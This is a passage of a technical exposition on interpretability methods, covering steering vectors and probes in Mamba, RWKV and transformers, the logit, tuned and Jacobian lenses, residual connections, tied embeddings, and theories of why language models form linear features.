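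To steer the models, Paulo and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed a behavior and answers that did not, then added the result to the residual stream. The closest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B, which were trained on the same text and fine-tuned on the same data. Across seven behaviors, the largest change in probability was 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. Steering for sycophancy had little effect on either model. RWKV-v5 responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also steered Mamba and RWKV-v5, but steering through the state and the stream together had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

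The same study fine-tuned the models to answer correctly in prompts that mentioned Alice and wrongly in prompts that mentioned Bob. It then trained linear probes for the correct answer on easy Alice prompts and tested them on hard Bob prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.76 on average in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. The direction thus carried over to new inputs in both models, which cannot be shown from a frozen linear map.

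Wang and Reid looked for intermediate concepts, such as the city a model has to identify on the way to an answer. They used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by its average effect on the final vector. They also fitted a version of the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the known concept at the best layer.

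| Task | Pythia 2.8B, logit lens | Mamba-2 2.7B, logit lens | Mamba-2, Jacobian lens on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.296 | 0.379 | 0.557 |
| Translation between languages | 0.214 | 0.449 | 0.615 |
| Order of operations | 0.583 | 0.647 | 0.795 |
| Poetry | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| Association | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.237 |
| Typo correction | 0.287 | 0.292 | 0.706 |

The logit lens did at least as well in Mamba-2 as in Pythia, so it does not need softmax attention. Mamba-2 has twice as many layers from which to pick the best one, so the scores don't show that it is more readable. Wang and Reid also point out that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of architecture.

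The state held concepts that the stream lenses missed. Partway through a question that Mamba-2 processed about the U.S. state containing the Space Needle, "Seattle" fell outside the stream's top 100 words at every layer. The state lens at layer 28 ranked it first throughout. Linear maps can therefore read concepts outside the residual stream. But the state is also a running sum, although the layer multiplies its old content by $G_t$ instead of copying it.

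Wang and Reid also tried to replace one concept with another along the lens directions. If $a$ and $b$ are the unit directions of the old and the new concept, their edit turns $x$ into

$$x + |x\cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

Editing both the stream and the state put the new concept among Mamba-2's top five next words in 333 of 335 trials. Editing only the stream did the same for Pythia in 298 of 399 trials. The direction of the edit mattered, since editing only Mamba-2's state succeeded in 258 trials and reversing that edit succeeded in none.

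The models had trouble reasoning with the new concept. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, they often answered a question about the first name with "Newton" instead of "Isaac". An alternative edit that swaps the two concepts' coordinates gave the requested answer in only 5 to 7 of 90 trials in Pythia and three Mamba models. These models had answered only 19 to 27 of the original questions correctly, so the low numbers partly reflect weak models.

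Two other studies provide less evidence about linear features. Sunku Mohan and colleagues steered state-space models and improved their benchmark scores by 8.27% on average, but their method multiplies existing activations by a constant rather than adding a concept direction. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, split the activations of a small Mamba and a small Pythia into learned features. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a strong match in Pythia.

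They counted a match as strong if both features were active on more than 35% of the tokens where either was. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, which ranged only from 23% to 41%, and did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance. The method also assumes that activations are sums of directions, so even a close match would not be independent evidence that concepts are linear.

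### Whether linear values favor linear features

Storing concepts as directions has some advantage in attention, because a head takes a weighted average over tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. A head that gives a plural noun a weight of 0.7 and a singular noun 0.3 outputs 0.7, which is the share of its attention on the plural noun. If plural nouns were instead marked with either 1 or −1, and singular nouns still with 0, a head that weighted one of each plural marking equally would output 0. It would output the same for two singular nouns, so no later layer could recover the difference from that output.

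Each head applies the same $W_O W_V$ to every token of every input. If "plural" had a different direction in every sentence, the head would write it to the stream along a different direction each time. This favors learning a constant direction, but the effect isn't specific to values, because the matrices that compute attention scores and those that read the stream into an MLP are also the same for every input.

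However, linear values do not guarantee linear features. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token loses little by averaging, so it can carry a circular representation of the weekdays to another position as a circle or an ellipse. Transformers with linear values do contain such circles. Values also do not determine how the embedding or an MLP first writes a concept at a token.

Linear values may therefore help make features linear, but they are not an independent cause. Evidence from Mamba and RWKV can't settle how much linear values help, because both architectures also move information mostly linearly. A direct test would be to train two equally good transformers, one with a nonlinear network in place of $W_V$, and compare how linear their features are. Until someone runs this test, the clearest benefit of linear values is that researchers can calculate exactly what a head moves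 once they know its attention pattern and the normalization scale.

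## Reading predictions from middle layers

The logit lens works well on GPT-2 and badly on several other transformers, although all of them add their layers' outputs to one vector. Researchers have since built two more lenses, which first transform the vector from a middle layer with a matrix fitted to the model, and these can give sensible readings where the logit lens fails. Their success is weaker evidence for the additive explanation than it seems, because a fitted matrix can also undo the arbitrary changes of coordinates that a network without residual connections allows.

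### Three lenses

All three lenses finish with the model's own last steps, the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. They differ in what happens to the middle vector $x_l$ before that:

$$\text{logit lens:}\quad W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)$$

$$\text{tuned lens:}\quad W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

$$\text{Jacobian lens:}\quad W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l x_l)$$

The logit lens uses the vector as it is, which assumes that the middle layer has the same coordinates as the last one. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating all the remaining layers as the identity. The tuned lens assumes that the coordinates differ by an affine map, with a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ trained for each layer.

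The Jacobian lens uses an average derivative:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $x_{l,t}$ is the vector at token position $t$, and the average runs over many texts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens relies on the average effect of a small change being a good enough substitute for the later layers. Because the average includes later positions, the lens covers what the model might output further on as well as the next token.

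The two-layer network from earlier shows how the lenses can give different predictions. Its vector after layer 1 is (1, 2), and its final vector is (2, 1). When $b > 1$, layer 2 with its skip connection turns $(a, b)$ into $(a + b - 1,\; 1)$. The derivative of this map turns $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\; 0)$, and the exact affine map also adds the constant (−1, 1).

| | Vector after the lens's map | Token A | Token B |
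|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Jacobian lens | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Tuned lens, ideally trained | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Final reading | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The logit lens predicts the wrong token, while the Jacobian lens predicts the right one but overestimates its lead, because a derivative omits the constant term. The tuned lens can be exact here, but because it is a single affine map, it can't also be exact for inputs below the threshold, where layer 2 adds nothing to the residual stream.

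Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix $I$ turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. To see where the identity comes from, let $D_i$ be the derivative of layer $i$'s output with respect to its input. At a single token position, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l} = (I + D_{L-1})\cdots(I + D_l) = I + \sum_i D_i + \sum_{i>j} D_i D_j + \dots$$

Each skip connection contributes the $I$ in one factor, and the product of these identity terms is the direct path described earlier. In a plain network the derivative is $D_{L-1}\cdots D_l$, so replacing it with the identity would drop the network's only path and add one it lacks. This is the most exact sense in which the logit lens depends on addition. The lens keeps the direct path and drops the other terms, so it works only if those terms do not change the reading much.

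### GPT-2 and the first failures

In 2020, nostalgebraist applied the output matrix to every layer of GPT-2 and found that the resulting predictions made intuitive sense and moved fairly steadily towards the model's final output. A comment under the post, *interpreting GPT*, describes a trade-off in the model between preserving a representation of the current token and producing one of the next token.

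Readers wondered why the logit lens works. In *All of Chris Krapu's Comments + Replies*, Krapu saw no reason for the order of the dimensions to be consistent across layers, and the lens would fail if that order changed. nostalgebraist replied, "Because the model has residual connections." This answers Krapu's question, because skip connections make it impossible to reorder the dimensions of one layer alone. It does not explain why a middle layer's vector would contain a guess at the next word.

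The lens soon failed on other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried keeping the last layer as part of the lens:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(x_l + F_L(x_l)\big)$$

where $F_L$ is the last layer. This helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in which the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The paper adds BLOOM and OPT 125M to the list of failures. In these two, the lens's top word was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers.

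These failures confirm that addition is not sufficient for the logit lens to work, but they are not all evidence against the same premise. When the lens returns the input token, as it does in Mamba's early layers, premise 3 fails, but this is not evidence against shared coordinates.

The logit lens can also fail because it in effect replaces everything the later layers write with zero. If those layers write roughly the same vector for every input, the final prediction depends on that vector, but the lens leaves it out, even if all layers use the same coordinates.

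The researchers measured the resulting bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over a large amount of text with the average final prediction. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A difference of 4 bits roughly means that the lens gives a typical word a sixteenth of the average probability it should have. The final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

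This bias makes it harder to interpret the lens's readings as a guess that improves layer by layer. If the lens gives the same words too little probability at every layer, one can predict, without seeing the text, how its readings will change. A guess that changed only because of new evidence would not change so predictably.

### Training a correction

The researchers trained the tuned lens by keeping the language model fixed and adjusting each $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. They used the model's own prediction as the target, rather than the actual next word, so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things the model hadn't learned. Each map started as the identity, so the lens began as a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total.

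The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on every model tested. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it had a lower perplexity at every layer. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. The tuned lens also had a much smaller bias. On BLOOM 560M, it helped whether or not the lens kept the last layer, so it corrects for more than the effect of that layer.

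The improvement alone does not show that the layers use different coordinates, because it could come from the constant $b_l$. For more direct evidence, the researchers compared the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. For two such matrices $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

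where the numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. It is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other. From layer 4 onwards, two coordinates with very large variance dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed them, the similarity fell smoothly as layers got further apart. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which matters for the logit lens because it is the layer that the output matrix suits.

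The paper calls this representational drift, but covariance can change without any concept changing direction. Suppose two independent coordinates each have a variance of 1 at one layer, and a later layer doubles the values of the first. Its variance becomes 4, and the similarity between the two layers falls to 0.86, although each concept still has the same direction.

A better test of whether directions keep their meaning is to train a map for one layer and use it at another. If neighbouring layers had unrelated coordinates, the map would be useless one layer away. In Pythia 12B, the map usually worked at nearby layers with a modest increase in loss, and the increase was larger where the two layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Directions therefore seem to change gradually with depth, as we would expect in a network that copies its vector and adds small updates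 to it. This fits the weaker claim that skip connections help layers share coordinates.

In early layers, though, the matrix may contribute very little. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Without its constant vector, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens, so its advantage at those layers came from this vector, which is the same for every input. Such a vector can lower a lens's average loss by making common words more likely. Starting each matrix at the identity and training it briefly could also keep it close to the identity, so this result doesn't prove that early and late layers share their coordinates.

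A trained map might also pick up information that the model itself doesn't use. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested this by finding the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's prediction. It measured how much the prediction changed after replacing the vector's component along a direction with its average value, then made the same replacement in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but not on the model.

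A second test compared how the predictions changed, as well as by how much. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the ten most important directions with values from a different text. The resulting changes in the lens's and the model's predictions agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore relies on information that the model uses. Both tests concern the next-token prediction, however, so they give little evidence about what else a middle layer might represent.

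### Concepts that the model does not output

Anthropic's researchers designed the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. They fitted it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its readings were noisy in roughly the first third of the model, contained coherent concepts from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and turned into the next-token prediction in the last few layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, also treats the middle layers as the lens's useful range.

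Anthropic's paper leaves open whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to find them. *U-Space* reports cleaner readings from earlier layers with a variant called the R-Lens, which changes how the derivatives are computed so that fewer errors build up. This suggests that at least some of the noise comes from the method.

The appendices compare the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must infer a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next word. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens gave "red" at layer 38 and ranked "Mars" lower.

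The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six sets, and the tuned lens recovered the fewest. The gap between the Jacobian and logit lenses was small for multi-step questions and associations, and large for the other four sets. On two sets, where the next token was a period or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost no concepts.

The researchers then removed each concept's direction from the stream. On multi-step questions, removing the direction given by the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much as removing the one given by either of the other lenses. So the Jacobian lens seems to find directions that matter more for the computation, as well as giving readings that are easier to interpret.

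The lenses rank differently on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The ranking therefore depends on what a lens is used for, and so does what counts as "readable".

The tuned and Jacobian lenses would be much closer under simpler conditions. Suppose that the final vector is a function $f(x)$ of the middle vector alone, and that $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix that best predicts $f(x)$ from $x$, in the sense of least squared error with a constant allowed, is

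$$B = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), x\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, $\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x) = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)]\,\Sigma$. Substituting this gives $B = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)]$, the average derivative that the Jacobian lens uses. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how far the two differ when the assumptions fail.

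Real models violate these assumptions. Some coordinates in transformers take extreme values that a Gaussian distribution would almost never produce, and the final vector also depends on other tokens. Suppose an earlier word makes both a certain feature in $x$ and a certain answer more likely. A trained map can use the feature to predict the answer even if no later layer uses that feature. The derivative excludes this correlation because it includes only effects that pass through $x$. This may be why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

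### A failed replication on GPT-2

The 2026 blog post that called the logit lens's assumption faulty also tested the Jacobian lens on two sizes of GPT-2, and the simpler logit lens did better. The blogger measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

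The first fit used 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but a second fit on 150 gave nearly the same result. Sample size may not be the main problem, since Anthropic found that as few as 10 prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a lens for GPT-2 could need more. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so the fit is sensitive to a few unusual tokens.

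The choice of measure matters more. Anthropic also found the Jacobian lens weakest on agreement with the next token, and the blogger did not test whether it recovers intermediate concepts. The choice of measure does not as easily explain why the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, since it averages over effects on later positions.

The experiment also shows that a good rank can be very weak evidence that a lens works. For each token, both lenses add the same constant to the logit, and this constant is strongly correlated with how common the token is. After the blogger subtracted it, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer of GPT-2 small worsened from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from favouring common words. When the blogger kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_l$, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of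 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The logit lens's strong result on GPT-2 therefore supports premise 3 mainly in the later layers. The result also comes from one family of models, on which the lens works unusually well.

### How much the direct path carries

Comparing the logit and Jacobian lenses shows how far the identity term dominates. For a word whose row in the unembedding matrix is $u$, the logit lens uses the direction $u$, and the Jacobian lens uses $J_l^\top u$. If only the direct path mattered, the two directions would be the same.

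In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared them for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. If the other paths' contribution were at right angles to $u$, a similarity of 0.06 would mean that it is about 17 times as long as the direct contribution, and a similarity of 0.79 that it is about 0.8 times as long.

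In Claude Sonnet 4.5, too, the directions are nearly at right angles in the first third of the layers and almost identical at the end. Anthropic's paper accordingly attributes the logit lens's success in late layers to residual connections. The identity term is present at every layer but dominates only near the final layer. Part of the difference comes from attention, because the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens, and the direct path contributes nothing to those effects.

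Zahedi and colleagues also added a word's direction to the vector at the last token, scaling the direction to the vector's length. With the logit lens's direction, the word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30. Random directions succeeded in at most 4% of cases. The researchers explain that the logit lens's direction "rides the residual connections to the output almost unchanged".

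So adding a direction that the output matrix reads has the same effect at layer 7 as at the end, at least for an addition this large. The model's own layers make little use of such directions that early. Zahedi and colleagues asked about the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. At the city's token, the state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. In this model, additions can affect the output directly from almost the first layers, but the middle layers mostly write in other directions. Premise 2, at least in the sense of comparable coordinates, can therefore hold without premise 3.

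The Jacobian lens's directions worked better than the logit lens's for changing the information used at later tokens. The researchers used each lens's directions to replace one country with another at the country's own token, in prompts asking for its capital. The model gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases at layer 20 with the Jacobian lens's directions and in 2% with the logit lens's. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other country worked in 99% of cases at its best layer.

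For antonyms and translations, neither lens's directions worked in more than 7% of cases, while copying the vector worked in 80% to 88%. The vector contained the information, but one average direction per word did not capture it. Words with more dictionary senses tended to be harder to read with the Jacobian lens at their own token, and the researchers suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only a word's consistent effects.

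The state questions also show that a concept can be readable without the model using it. Both lenses found "Texas" at the Dallas token and later at the last token of the question. Replacing it with "California" at the Dallas token changed the answer to California's capital. Such replacements worked for 92% of the pairs of states tested, but for at most 8% when made at the last token. On the Dallas question, replacing the state at the last token made the model answer with the state's name instead of its capital. A sensible word from a lens shows that the output matrix can decode the vector, but an intervention is needed to show what the model does with it.

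### The current token and the next

In a transformer, the vector at each position starts as the embedding of the current token, and the model has to turn it into a prediction of the next one. Skip connections carry the embedding forward, so at first they preserve the current token instead of the next. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measured when this changes by applying the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and checking whether the current or the next token was among the top five tokens at each layer.

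The change came around layer 17 of 26. At the word "chord" in an article about the Fourier transform, the early layers gave "chord", later ones gave words such as "itself", and layers from 18 on gave the correct next word, "into". At other positions, the middle layers gave fragments of program code. Similarity measurements on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed comparable transitions at other depths.

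Addition could therefore explain why the output matrix can decode the early layers of such a model, but the result there is the input. The prediction appears only after later layers have overwritten the input. The logit lens can show steady progress toward the answer only if the layers also start writing the next token early.

Reading the current token also depends on tied embeddings, which means using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Mamba, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and many other models do this. In these models, each token enters the stream as its own row of the output matrix. A row's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is usually larger than its dot product with other rows, so the lens returns the input token.

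Some writers think the logit lens works because of tied embeddings. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, attributes the alignment between GPT-2's middle and last layers to tying, and claims that models without it can rotate their coordinates from layer to layer. If this were right, tying rather than addition would explain why the logit lens works.

However, the logit lens fails on BLOOM, OPT 125M and GPT-Neo, which also have tied embeddings, so neither tying nor addition is sufficient for it to work. Tying also constrains the coordinates only at the two ends of the network. In a network with tied embeddings but without skip connections, one could still change the coordinates between two middle layers and adjust those layers to match, leaving both ends unchanged. With skip connections, any change of coordinates has to be the same throughout the network, whether or not the embeddings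 are tied.

Tying the embeddings could even make predictions harder to read in early layers. Ignoring normalization, the direct path from input to output scores each possible next token by the dot product of its output row with the current token's embedding. If the two matrices are separate, training can make "San" raise the score of "Francisco" along this path without "Francisco" raising the score of "San". With tied embeddings, the two scores must be equal because a dot product doesn't depend on order. The layers then have to do more to turn the current token's embedding into a prediction of the next token.

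The models researchers have compared differ in size, training data and much else, so this effect is possible but hasn't been measured. Training the same transformer twice, once with tied and once with separate matrices, would show how much tying matters.

### What a fitted lens adds

A fitted lens's reading can also depend on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* fitted lenses on different texts and applied them to the same vectors. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt, while refitting on text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and on German gave different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

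The English and German readings were still often related. The researchers split the rows of the unembedding matrix into components that words with related meanings, including translations, can share. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same component contributed most to the top word of both lenses for 81% of prompts. The vector thus seems to determine much of the meaning, while the fitted matrix influences which word appears and in which language. A lens that shows English words is therefore weak evidence that a model "thinks in English".

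For the question of addition, the important point is that a fitted lens doesn't need shared coordinates. In a plain network, as shown earlier, one can change the coordinates of a single middle layer with an invertible matrix $Q$, so that its vector becomes $Qx$. The derivative of the final vector with respect to the new middle vector is the old derivative times $Q^{-1}$, so the Jacobian lens computes

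$$(J_l\,Q^{-1})(Qx) = J_l x$$

and its reading stays exactly the same. The tuned lens can do the same by learning $A_l Q^{-1}$ instead of $A_l$. So both lenses are immune to the very changes that make the logit lens arbitrary on plain networks.

In the two-layer example without layer 2's skip connection, layer 2 turns (1, 2) into (1, −1), so the network still predicts token A. The logit lens, applied to (1, 2) after layer 1, predicts B. The derivative now maps $(a, b)$ to $(b, -b)$, which gives (2, −2), so the Jacobian lens correctly predicts A. An affine map that also adds (−1, 1) gives the exact output, (1, −1).

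The tuned lens paper compares its method to model stitching, in which researchers connect the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. In earlier experiments, an affine map between the two parts was enough to keep most of the performance. The two networks were trained separately and have no common residual stream, so an affine map can work even between layers that don't share one.

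A fitted lens might still fail on some plain networks. If a middle layer stored its information in a way that no linear map could read, the tuned lens would fail too, and the average derivative might be close to zero. Success with a fitted lens is therefore evidence that the information is linearly readable, which is more relevant to linear features than to shared coordinates. The logit lens is the only one of the three that isn't fitted, so its success on a transformer trained without skip connections would be the most surprising and informative.

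## How the training objective can produce linear features

When a fitted lens works, it shows that a linear map can read a middle layer, but not why the network stores concepts in a linearly readable form. One explanation relies on the training objective rather than on skip connections. A language model's logits are a linear function of its final vector, so training on next-token prediction can favour marking a concept with the same offset in every context. This explains the last layer well, but applying it to the middle layers requires a further step.

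### Four properties of a linear feature

So far, a concept has counted as a linear feature if a linear map can read it and adding its direction changes it. These are two separate properties, and people who call a concept linear often assume two more. For a vector $h$, the four are:

1. Readable: a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + b$, gives the concept's value.
2. Steerable: adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes the model's behavior as if the concept had changed, without affecting unrelated concepts.
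3. Additive: $h$ is a sum with one vector per concept, and each concept's vector stays the same whatever other concepts are present.
4. One-dimensional: a single direction is enough for all the concept's values.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives formal definitions based on counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in only one concept. Its "measurement" and "intervention" definitions correspond to readable and steerable. Its "subspace" definition requires the differences within all pairs to be positive multiples of one vector, so "queen" minus "king" must point the same way as "woman" minus "man". This roughly combines additive and one-dimensional, but allows the differences to vary in length.

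A concept can be readable from a vector even if changing it there doesn't affect the output. Suppose a model sets both coordinates of a vector to 1 for French text and to 0 for English text, but later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate identifies the language perfectly, yet adding (0, 1) doesn't change the output. Similarly, in the Gemma model discussed earlier, a lens could decode the U.S. state at the last token of the question, but replacing the state there rarely changed the answer as intended.

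A probe can also detect the wrong concept. Park and colleagues give the example of training text whose French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe for gender could then partly detect French, and adding its weights to the vector might make the output more French as well as more male.

Even without such correlations, a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a steering vector of (1, 0) has to become (2, 0) to have the same effect, but a probe's weights of (1, 0) have to become (0.5, 0) to give the same reading.

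Representing concepts as directions that add together does not guarantee that each concept can be read from the sum. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) could mean the first two together or the third alone. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear access as separate requirements. It finds that a network can meet both and still store exponentially more features than it has neurons.

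### From token odds to a constant offset

The argument from the output layer starts with softmax. Let $h(x)$ be the final vector, after normalization, for a context $x$, and let $u_y$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. Suppose that switching a concept on turns $x$ into $x'$ and multiplies the odds of each token $y$ against a reference token, labelled 0, by a factor $k_y$ that is the same in every context. Then

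$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(u_y-u_0)$$

$$\log k_y = \big(h(x')-h(x)\big)\cdot(u_y-u_0)$$

$$h(x') = h(x)+v$$

The first line holds because the softmax denominators cancel. The second line is the first line for $x'$ minus the first line for $x$. This gives one equation per token, none of which depends on the context. If the differences $u_y-u_0$ span the whole space, only one vector $v$ satisfies all the equations, so the concept has the same offset in every context.

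For example, let the rows for "he", "she" and "it" be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a concept multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 20 and the odds of "it" against "he" by 4, its offset is (log 20, log 4), or about (3.0, 1.4), in every context.

Such a concept can be steered at the last layer, because adding $v$ changes the odds by exactly the right factors. It may not be readable, though, because variation in other concepts along the same direction can hide the offset.

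The condition is also strict. Changing a monarch's gender in a text greatly changes the odds of "queen" against "king", but changing a player's gender in a commentary on a chess game should hardly affect them. No single offset can produce both results, so we should expect real concepts to have a constant offset only approximately, or only in some contexts.

The argument does not depend on how the network computed $h$. If two networks of different designs give the same probabilities, the first line also implies that a linear map relates their final vectors, provided that each network's output rows span its space. A constant offset in one network's final vectors then corresponds to a constant offset in the other's. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a more general "all-or-none" theorem that, under specific conditions, such linear properties hold in all models with the same output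 distribution or in none of them. So at the last layer, skip connections could affect these linear properties only by changing what the network predicts.

Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B on 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For each word pair expressing a concept, they took the difference between the two words' output rows and compared it with the average difference over the concept's other pairs. The differences lined up much better than those from random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction they computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated the model's final vectors for French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

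They also steered the model by adding a small vector to $h$ at the last layer, which made "queen" the top prediction after "Long live the" instead of "king". This is weaker evidence about the network's internal states, because adding a fixed vector to $h$ changes the log-odds of two tokens by the same amount in every context. The result depends on how the output rows are arranged. The Wikipedia test is more informative because the network had to compute the vectors in that test from the text.

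### Jiang and colleagues' model

The derivation assumes that the network has learned the right odds. It does not address whether training favours linear features when the odds shift by different factors in different contexts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this question in a simplified model of language.

In their model, a set of binary concepts determines the next token, and each token corresponds to exactly one combination of values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". Only the concepts that the context fixes affect the probabilities of the others.

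The network is two lookup tables, one with a vector $f$ for each context and one with a vector $g$ for each token. Training adjusts the vectors, using the same next-token cross-entropy loss as before, so that the softmax of their dot products matches the true probabilities. There are no layers between a context and its vector, so there are no skip connections.

Cross-entropy training contributes to linearity through the odds that the model learns. If the learned odds of "female" against "male" are the same in all contexts that leave gender open, regardless of the other concepts, then the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with each of these contexts' vectors as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". Jiang and colleagues prove that the two differences are parallel within the subspace that the context vectors span. This equal-odds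 condition holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language in general.

Gradient descent, the training rule that repeatedly moves the weights downhill, helps with contexts that do fix gender. If the context says that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so making the difference between the two token vectors longer always lowers the loss. In a simplified version of the problem, the loss for one pair with difference $\Delta$ is

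$$e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the vectors of a context that fixes the concept as present and one that fixes it as absent. As $\Delta$ grows, its direction approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin for its length. That direction depends on $w_1$ and $w_0$ but not on the word pair, so all pairs end up parallel.

Suppose $w_1$ is (1, 0) and $w_0$ is (0, 1), and the differences for two word pairs start in opposite directions, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After following the gradient for 10 units of time, they reach (2.54, −2.34) and (2.34, −2.54), and their cosine similarity is above 0.99.

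Jiang and colleagues prove that if the context vectors are also trained, and all vectors start at right angles to one another with equal lengths, the differences between context vectors align with the differences between token vectors. But these theorems cover only the subproblem, in which every word pair shares the same two contexts. They also show that, with three concepts, the direction of the second can depend on the value of the first if no training context fixes the third. Linearity in their model therefore requires sufficiently varied contexts.

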